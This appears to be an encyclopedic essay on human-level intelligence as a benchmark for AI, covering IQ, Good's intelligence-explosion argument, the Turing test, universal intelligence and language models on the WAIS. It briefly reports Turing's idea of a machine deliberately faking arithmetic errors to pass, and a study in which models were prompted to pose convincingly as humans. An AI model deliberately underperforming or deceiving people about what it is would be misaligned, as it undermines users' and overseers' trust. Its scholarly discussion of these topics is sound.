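# Human-level intelligence as a benchmark for machines, and the argument from raising IQ

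## What "human-level" means and why it matters

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that is as capable as a human being. The phrase is about as old as the field, and people most often use it to measure how intelligent a machine is by comparing its results with those of humans. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare their systems, often work this way. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), which criticizes this practice, lists examples from language understanding to Go and StarCraft in which human performance is the main yardstick and the aim is to beat it.

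People also use the comparison with humans as a premise, arguing that if humans cannot do something, a machine of human-level intelligence could not do it either. The economist Bryan Caplan (in 2013) and the writer Ted Chiang (in 2021) made the best-known argument of this kind, which is that very intelligent people have never managed to raise anyone's IQ, so there is little reason to expect a machine to raise its own.

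The fact that humans can't do something doesn't generally show that a human-level machine can't. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) mentions that humans can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but nobody would infer from this that a computer can't. A human failure is evidence about a machine only if the machine shares the cause of that failure, and calling the machine "human-level" doesn't settle whether it does.

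### Which human, at which tasks, at what cost

In 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, said in the same week that human-level AI was still far off. Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* reported both predictions and pointed out that nobody agrees on what counts as human-level. The forecasts alone don't show whether the two men disagreed only about machines or also about what "human-level" means.

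What counts as "human-level" depends first on which human is the comparison. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), likewise uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Other people set a far higher bar. A post on the forum LessWrong, *taboo human level intelligence*, discusses a forecasting question on which a machine succeeds if it outscores at least two of three humans in a two-hour exam. The post's author, a physics graduate of a leading university, was not at all confident of passing.

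Even "average" is hard to define in practice. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that AI researchers tend to compare their systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. They want to keep humans as the reference, but they think whether a system counts as human-level currently depends on the benchmark and on which people were sampled.

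People with textbooks and computers can do more than people without them, so a human-level benchmark becomes harder to meet as technology improves. Genewein and colleagues describe an absurd extreme in which humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first inventing one and then asking it. To rule this out, they measure AGI against today's median individual, and they require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

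A second ambiguity does more damage, I think it is fair to say, than the choice of human.

"Human-level" can mean that a machine equals a human on balance, or that it at least equals a human at everything. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, examined the second, stricter definition. Because a machine's skills develop at different rates, it meets this definition only when its weakest skill reaches the human standard, and by then its other skills have long since passed that standard. For example, *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) says that a human-level AI built at the time of writing would have been much better than humans at arithmetic. A machine that meets the strict definition would therefore be far superhuman at most things, even though the term suggests one roughly equal to people.

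The looser reading, that a machine equals humans on balance, avoids this problem but requires someone to decide how much each strength and weakness counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a scheme that lists every type of mental task, weights each one, and produces a general intelligence score of 3.56. Another scheme, about as plausible, would produce a very different score. AI Impacts also notes that economic value can't replace these weights, since a company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker even though the microscope isn't intelligent at all.

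Whether a machine counts as human-level can also depend on its cost. A machine that did everything a person does for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level in one sense but too expensive to replace employees. AI Impacts suggests that human-level ability at any cost matters for how people will react to such a machine, or whether it might seize resources illicitly, while human-level ability at human cost matters for jobs and economic growth. Surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022 used a definition that combines the strict reading with human cost, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

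Grace warned that a human-level machine built at any cost could arrive years before an affordable one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, a figure they consider conservative. If costs fell fourfold each year, the ten-billion-dollar machine would cost $100,000 after a little over eight years.

### IQ and the general factor

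The argument about raising IQ depends on what an IQ is. A modern test compares a person's raw result with those of a sample of people of about the same age, and places it on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A score of 115 puts someone above roughly 84 percent of the sample, and 130 above roughly 98 percent. When publishers revise a test, they set the average of a new sample to 100, so even if everyone became equally better at the test overnight, the next edition would still report an average of 100.

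Because IQ is a rank, extreme scores are hard to interpret. On this scale, about one person in 76 billion would score 200, and 76 billion is several times the number of people alive. Saying that a machine has an IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning. According to *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a paper on the diagnosis of learning disabilities, IQ scores are also at best ordinal. They put people in order, but the step from 100 to 115 need not be the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145.

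A single score is useful because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, even when the tests look unrelated. Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that the psychologist John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies and found positive correlations in every one. The general factor, or g, is a statistical factor that captures this shared tendency. It accounts for about 40 percent of the differences between people's scores on a varied set of tests, and two different sets of tests rank people on g in much the same order.

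Deary and colleagues say that nobody knows what produces g. The most common interpretation is that it reflects a real general ability that causes good performance across tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* sets out an alternative, that g is a consequence of test performance, a summary that doesn't reflect any single underlying ability. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes a related controversy over whether a pattern found by comparing people can be interpreted as an ability within one person.

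Testing one of a person's skills is a way to estimate others because these skills are correlated in humans. Chalmers cautions that it is "far from trivial" that the same correlations will hold in artificial systems. Until someone shows that they do, a machine's high score on an intelligence test is evidence only of how well it does on that test and similar tasks.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

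The prospect that Caplan and Chiang doubt goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With one step that Chalmers makes explicit, the argument runs:

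1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than any human.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than the best that humans can design. Humans designed the machine itself, so it can design something better than itself.
4. Its successor can do the same in turn, and so on, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

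Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

The argument uses human level as a benchmark twice. The bar is the cleverest human in step 1, and in step 3 the machine has to beat human designers. Matching an average person would not be enough for step 3, since the average person does not design AI systems. An earlier piece by Good (1962) also relies on exceptional ability and machine design. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then a baby, then "the baby Newton". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and more economical design.

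Chalmers fills the gap with a separate premise that once people can build a machine of average human intelligence, they will soon improve the same method until it produces one more intelligent than any human. He also shows that the argument does not require general intelligence. It needs only a capacity that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming ability, and a link from that capacity to the abilities people care about. In principle, the process could even begin below human level, so a machine that was very poor at most human tasks could still matter a great deal if it was good enough at designing machines.

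Chalmers identifies the weak point as what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This might be false because the gains might shrink. If one generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, the next gains 5 percent, and the next 2.5 percent, with the gain halving each time, the total never gets much past 21 percent. More intelligent systems might also not be better designers. Thorstad (2022) presses the objection about growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions and that Chalmers's defence does not rescue it. The argument from IQ also challenges the proportionality thesis, because higher intelligence in humans seems not to have brought the ability to create more intelligence.

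### Three senses of "difference in kind"

Whether human experience is a good guide here depends on how machines differ from people. A difference in degree means having more or less of the same thing. A "difference in kind" can mean at least three things, and a machine can differ from people in one of these ways but not the others.

It can mean a different profile of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman skill in some areas with subhuman performance in others, and sometimes makes errors that few humans would make. This mainly threatens the human comparison as a measure, since it undermines ranking all intelligent beings on one scale. Language models' results on human intelligence tests, and benchmarks scaled to human performance, test this sense.

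The difference can also lie in the mechanism. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which only has to match our performance. *Position* (2023), a paper on levels of AGI, takes the success of transformers, the network design behind current language models, as a sign that AGI does not strictly require brain-like processes. Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, tests only outward behaviour. Go programs and a language model's arithmetic are better tests of whether a machine works as we do, because researchers can examine how the system reaches its answer.

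Finally, machines may differ from brains in how people, or the machines themselves, can alter and copy them. Developers have an AI system's complete code. Genewein and colleagues point out that they can copy the system together with everything in its memory, stop and restart it, run it faster on better hardware, and pool what many copies have learned. None of this is possible with a brain. Chalmers makes a similar point about methods of producing intelligence. He argues that programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, but that people don't have more intelligent children by getting better at sex.

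An emulated brain, a computer simulation close enough to reproduce a person's behaviour, shows how far this last sense can differ from the others. It would have a human profile and, at the relevant level of detail, a human mechanism, yet its owners could copy it a thousand times and run it at ten times the speed. A measure built for humans would suit it well, but an inference from what humans have failed to do to their own brains might not apply to it.

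That is why alterability matters most for the argument from IQ. The argument itself, the record of attempts to raise human intelligence, compilers that compile themselves, and AI systems that do AI research are all relevant to it. But access to a system isn't enough to settle the question, because someone can have a perfect copy and not know which change would make it more intelligent.

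## Turing's imitation game and intelligence unlike ours

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because the answer would depend on how people happen to use the words "machine" and "think". The game became the best-known way of comparing a machine with a person.

In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them questions and tries to work out from their typed answers which of them is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong guess and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he gives the woman's part to a man. This version, with one machine and one human, is roughly what people now call the Turing test.

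The players type their answers so that their physical traits don't affect the result. Turing didn't want to mark a machine down for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Questions can cover almost any other subject, and his samples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. In his imagined dialogue, the answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

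Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

### The objection Turing raised himself

If a machine has to fake bad arithmetic to pass, the imitation game seems to penalize it for being unlike us. Turing raised this objection himself and called it "a very strong one". A man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Nobody would conclude from this that he can't think. A machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing replied only that if someone does build a machine that plays the game well, the objection need not trouble us.

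The reply works because it is only about machines that pass. The test has to be sufficient for intelligence, meaning that everything that passes is intelligent, but it doesn't have to be necessary, meaning that everything intelligent passes. If Turing is right, a pass shows that a machine is intelligent, while a fail shows very little, because the machine might be stupid or might be intelligent in a way that doesn't produce human answers. For example, a program that proved deep theorems but couldn't hold an everyday conversation would fail.

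Whether passing is sufficient is more controversial. Turing argued that it is, because people have only behaviour to go on when they judge each other. Nobody can feel another person's thoughts, so people adopt what he calls the "polite convention that everyone thinks", and examiners use oral exams to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it by rote. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle disagreed. In a survey of intelligence tests in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarize the objection by describing a machine that passes by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Nobody could build the table, but it is logically possible, and such a machine would not seem intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that the same objection applies to any test that considers only external behaviour, which includes most intelligence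 tests. The alternative is to look inside the system, as researchers have done with some Go programs and language models.

### The seagull test

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) accepts that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence but argues that the test is nearly useless. He imagines a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight, but each definition also fits something that doesn't fly. A tossed pebble moves through the air, clouds stay up for hours, and penguins have both wings and feathers. So the philosophers decide to track a real seagull on one radar screen and the candidate machine on another. They can run any experiment they like, and they will certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell which is which.

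The islanders' test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps every seagull from elsewhere. French concludes that it tests for flight as Nordic seagulls practise it, just as Turing's test is for intelligence as humans practise it.

French expects machines to fail because people pick up a vast network of unconscious associations by living. He calls a question "subcognitive" if the answer reveals that network. His interrogator polls some people in advance, puts the same questions to both candidates, and identifies as human the one whose answers are closer to the poll. One test measures how quickly each candidate recognizes "butter" as a word after seeing "bread". Since someone might object that this has nothing to do with intelligence, French also proposes asking for ratings. Candidates would rate from 0 to 10 how plausible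 "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. French expects people to reject the cereal name and rather like the bear's, although neither word is in any dictionary. He would also ask for ratings of dry leaves as hiding places and pens as weapons.

French doesn't think anyone could ban such questions, because a serious test of intelligence has to ask about categories and analogies, and those questions depend on the same associations. Enough questions would reveal even irrelevant facts about the body. For example, a being exactly like us except for having eyes on its knees could be identified by its different associations with crawling, cycling and long trousers.

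The claim that a machine could be intelligent and still fail the test seems right, and Turing had more or less conceded it. The weaker claim, that only a machine with a human sort of life could pass, is a prediction. French considers two ways a machine could get human associations. Programmers could enter them by hand, or the machine could experience the world as people do. Language models use a third, learning from huge amounts of text written by people who did have those experiences. Experiments are needed to find out whether text carries enough of the associations.

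### What aeroplanes and birds can show

People often use the comparison with flight on its own. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so a machine needn't think the way people do to be intelligent.

The comparison with seagulls is a good argument against requiring resemblance, since a jet can fly even though it fails the seagull test. It also shows that engineers can sometimes achieve the same result as nature by a quite different mechanism. This leaves open the possibility of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence.

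But the comparison with flight assumes that we can recognize the result without checking it against a bird. A jet stays up and goes where the pilot steers it, and nobody disputes that it flies, even if they can't define "flying". Intelligence has no equally obvious check, and people who have read the same output from the same machine disagree about whether it is intelligent. The comparison therefore shows that being unlike us doesn't rule out intelligence, but it can't show that any particular machine is intelligent. French seems to see this, because he ends by asking for a theory of intelligence in terms of abilities such as learning new concepts and making analogies. He also wants a measure that, unlike the Turing test, has degrees and would put a dog above a sparrow and a sparrow above a spider.

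The comparison with flight also depends on the assumption that intelligence is a matter of results. If Block and Searle are right that a lookup table wouldn't be intelligent however well it talked, then intelligence also depends on how a machine gets its answers, which the comparison omits.

Even for flight, "better than a bird" has no single meaning. An airliner is faster than any gull but can't land on a cliff ledge, so ranking the two requires deciding how much each ability counts. Judging whether a machine is "human-level on balance" requires the same kind of decision.

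### GPT-4.5 passes

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's three-party game with current AI systems. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator chatted by text with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

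The main candidates were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Each played with two different prompts. The short prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave some background, and the longer one added a persona. In the Prolific study, the persona was an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, leaves out full stops and mostly answers in fewer than five words. The weaker comparison systems were GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the system as the human.

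| System | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa, persona | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| LLaMa, no persona | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21 | 17 | 25 |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators don't pick out the human significantly more often than chance. Interrogators who guessed at random would let every system pass, so the study included ELIZA as a check, and interrogators did beat chance against it. GPT-4.5 with the persona passed by a wide margin, with interrogators choosing it over the real human nearly three times out of four. GPT-4.5 passed even without the persona under Turing's looser standard, which allows interrogators to be right up to 70 percent of the time. They were right in 64 percent of those games, although the undergraduates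 alone were right in 72 percent.

The most informative result is the gap between 36 percent without the persona prompt and 73 percent with it. Both conditions used the same model. The prompt didn't make it better at reasoning, and told it not to show broad knowledge of the world. A measure of intelligence shouldn't double when someone tells the subject to act less knowledgeable. Jones and Bergen reply that it makes no difference whether the behaviour comes from the prompt or the model, since developers could train the persona in. That is a fair answer to anyone who says the system didn't really pass, but it doesn't change what the test measured. Jones and Bergen themselves call it a test of "humanlikeness" and not a direct test of intelligence.

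The interrogators' questions and reasons support the same conclusion. They made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They most often cited the witness's writing style as the reason for their verdict. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Verdicts based on a witness *not* knowing something were among the most accurate, which extends Turing's point about deliberate arithmetic mistakes to gaps in knowledge.

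As Jones and Bergen say, the model still had to seem more human than the actual person on the other half of the screen. To do that, it had to follow the conversation and answer in context, so tricks such as bad punctuation don't explain the result on their own. They showed that in 2025 a suitably prompted model could stand in for a stranger in a short text chat. The median game had eight messages and lasted just over four minutes.

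This weakens French's prediction but doesn't refute it. No interrogator used polled ratings of invented cereals, and eight messages are too few for the fifty or more questions he had in mind. But he claimed that any reasonable set of questions would include subcognitive ones. In half of the games interrogators asked about things like opinions, emotions and humour, and a machine that had not lived a human life still passed. Turing had warned about predictions like French's, because he thought that people who say a machine will never do some particular thing are generalizing from the machines they have seen, much as English children decide that everybody speaks English.

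The Prolific study was itself a replication of the one with undergraduates. Later researchers have changed the game. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) compares the same models in a simple and an enhanced version of the test, and reports that the setting, the participants and the length of the test all affect which models pass. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations into a benchmark for AI judges. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people and GPT models act as interrogators and judge answers from people, GPT-4 or GPT-5. The last two use recorded material, so neither independently confirms the 73 percent figure.

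### A yardstick without humans

If the trouble with Turing's test is that it measures resemblance to people, one response is to define intelligence without mentioning people at all. Legg and Hutter tried this. They compared definitions by psychologists and concluded that what these share is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula, which they call universal intelligence:

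$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses a next action. It can be a program, an animal or a person at a keyboard.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that produces observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. A game of chess is an example. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
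- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is simple in this sense, because a short loop prints it, while a long random string is complex.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

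The sum $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's average performance across all environments, with simple ones counting most. Some weighting is needed because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 as the next, but no intelligence test would accept 58.

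The definition gives sensible results in some cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played only chess, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that just records which actions brought rewards would score higher. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward across every environment in $E$, using these weights, but no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank. They suggest that people might score lower than some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialized for information from human senses.

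Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on turning the definition into a practical test. Better approximations would still leave a deeper problem, however.

### How a change of weights reverses a ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, an idealized general-purpose computer on which to measure program length. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, and that programs are unrealistically short to keep the arithmetic easy. On machine 1, the three environments take 1, 2 and 3 bits to describe. Machine 2 has a built-in instruction for bargaining games but makes patterns awkward to write, so the same environments take 3, 2 and 1 bits.

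| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Weight, machine 1 | Weight, machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a repeating pattern | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Escaping from a maze | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bargaining with another player | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

With machine 1, agent A scores 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.0125, or about 0.59, and agent B scores about 0.38. With machine 2, A scores about 0.29 and B about 0.56. Neither agent has changed, and both do as well in each environment as they did before.

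Legg and Hutter knew about this and argued that changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if people use simple reference machines. But each one-bit change in $K$ changes a weight by a factor of two. The machines in the example differ by at most two bits, which allows a factor of four and is enough to reverse the ranking. A difference of 20 bits allows a factor of about a million.

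Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as you like. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever after it does anything else. A reference machine on which this environment has a very short program gives it most of the weight, so doing nothing scores nearly as high as any policy can.

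The same method can make AIXI score near zero. Suppose that in one environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If that environment gets 99.9 percent of the weight, AIXI, still using its original weights, scores at most 0.001, while the best agent scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is subjective because it depends on the choice of machine.

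These are rigged cases, and Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind them should count as unnatural. The theorems don't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether a person is rated more intelligent than a chess computer. But we lack a definition of "natural" that would exclude the rigged machines. One could require that a machine be easy to translate into some standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

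Other critics question the weights even when the machine is a sensible choice. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that was used to justify giving simple environments more weight.

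Leike and Hutter proved that, when all computable environments count, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. This rules out using that standard to define "more intelligent" without weighting the environments. Wherever two agents first act differently, for either choice there is an environment that rewards it forever and punishes the other, so each agent does better than the other in some environment. An agent can meet the standard only on a shorter list of environments, which someone has to choose. The obvious list is the tasks that people care about, but using it makes the definition depend on humans again.

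## Language models on human intelligence tests

The intelligence test already gives psychologists a weighted list of mental tasks that people care about. A person's score is useful because it helps predict how they will do at school, at work and on other tests. Researchers can give a language model the same test and mark it the same way, but that doesn't mean the score has the same meaning.

### Scores of 145 and 81

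The usual IQ test for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS). In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave parts of it to six OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models from 2024. They turned the questions into written prompts, with pictures where necessary. Trained clinical psychologists marked the answers by the WAIS rules and compared the results with people's. The team left out the subtests that require hand movements, such as arranging blocks, so the models got no score for processing speed.

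The models did extremely well with words and digits. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 for verbal comprehension, higher than 99.9 percent of people, and several models reached the maximum of 150 for working memory, which includes repeating digits backwards and mental arithmetic. They did much worse on perceptual reasoning, which covers tasks like completing a visual pattern or finding what is missing from a picture. The best score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 81, around the 10th percentile, and the other five models were all below the 1st percentile.

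Averaging Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores of 145 with words and 81 with pictures gives 113, which would suggest a fairly bright person, but it hides the most important result, the 64-point gap. Averaging a person's scores loses fairly little because gaps this large almost never occur in people. If the two scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.6 in people (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), the gap between a person's scores has a standard deviation of about 13 points, and roughly one person in a million would score 64 points higher with words than with pictures.

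To test newer models, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote nine subtests of their own, with 428 questions, many of them far too hard for people. Their sequences run to 1,600 items, for example, while the WAIS stops at eight or nine digits. They gave the questions to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. Adjusted for difficulty, the odds of a correct answer were about ten times as high for Gemini 2.5 Pro as for 1.5 Flash, and more than fifty times as high for 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's models, up to GPT-5.4, were similarly uneven in visual reasoning.

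Two of the subtests use the same algebra to work out which shapes would balance a set of scales, but one describes the scales in words and the other shows a picture. Successive models came close to mastering the written version but improved much more slowly on the pictures, so weak algebra can't be the main reason for their mistakes there. They hardly improved at all at finding the missing part of an image. The team suspects a limit in the models' architecture that more computing power and data may not remove. It also mentions a shortage of suitable images in the training data, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

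### Why validity in people doesn't carry over

A language model may have seen the test before, because the enormous amount of text it learns from can include published test questions and their answers. A psychologist who found out that a patient had memorized the answer key would discard the score. Developers can also prepare a system for a type of question without using the actual questions. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s. Its performance largely reflected the intelligence of its programmer, who worked out how to solve a type of test problem and wrote the solution into the code.

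New questions help with this, but a harder problem remains even if a model has never seen anything like the test. Psychologists can draw broad conclusions about a person from an hour or two of questions only because people's abilities are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that these correlations hold "in one species".

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, compare giving human tests to AI to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. They argue that a psychological test's makers calibrate it on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, so anyone using it on language models has to check the calibration again and check whether the trait it measures exists in them in the same form.

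Psychologists have a standard way to make that check. In its simplest version, they assume that a score on one question depends on an underlying ability as follows:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

- $X_i$ is the score on question $i$.
- $\xi$ is the ability that the test is supposed to measure, which nobody can observe directly.
- $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the score on this question depends on the ability.
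- $\alpha_i$ is how easy the question is for someone at the zero point of the ability scale.
- $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else, such as luck or a lapse of attention.

The test has *measurement invariance* if two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic problem in complicated English fails this condition. A native speaker will probably score higher than a recent immigrant who is equally good at arithmetic, because $\alpha_i$ differs between the two groups. Researchers who compared the groups' average scores would mistake a difference in English for one in arithmetic.

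Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' vocabulary subtest suggests that something similar happens with machines. They chose rarer words to make the questions harder, but the models did about as well on these as on common words. Vocabulary is informative about people because someone who knows a very rare word has probably read a lot and remembered it well. When a model is trained on a large part of the internet, nearly every word appears many times in its training data, so the same correct answer is much weaker evidence of anything else. This isn't a formal test of invariance, which would require comparing the models' answers with people's answers to the same questions.

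A model can even get a human-looking score by giving the same answer to every question. Personality questionnaires often have people rate statements from 1 to 5, with the scale reversed for some statements so that agreeing with everything doesn't produce an extreme result. As Sühr and colleagues explain, identical answers can therefore average out near the middle of the scale, which is also roughly where the average person scores.

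They call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score as strong evidence of a human trait. That seems a little too strong, because researchers can check for invariance and might find it in some tests. If a model solves a maths problem, we know it can solve that problem, and we need no theory of intelligence to say so. But the burden of proof is rightly on anyone who draws conclusions about its general abilities, who has to show that those abilities are correlated in models as they are in humans.

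### An AGI score built from human abilities

The most ambitious attempt to use human tests on machines is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), which defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. More than thirty people signed the paper, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of deep learning.

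Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory has three levels, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. The definition covers ten broad abilities and leaves out physical ones such as touch and movement. Each ability is worth 10 percent, and a system that scores 100 percent counts as an AGI.

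| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a long passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Update a list of digits | 2 | 4 |
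| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal, copy text | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A system can't earn more than 10 points for any ability. GPT-5 knows far more facts than a well-educated adult, but this extra knowledge doesn't make up for its poor memory. The definition therefore uses "human-level" in the strict sense that a machine has to match people at everything, though it gives partial credit to machines that fall short.

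The 57 percent score is for a 2025 model and is weak evidence of how the best current models would do. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed only the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the scores from the original table. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Hendrycks's co-author Adam Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that some system will score at least 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

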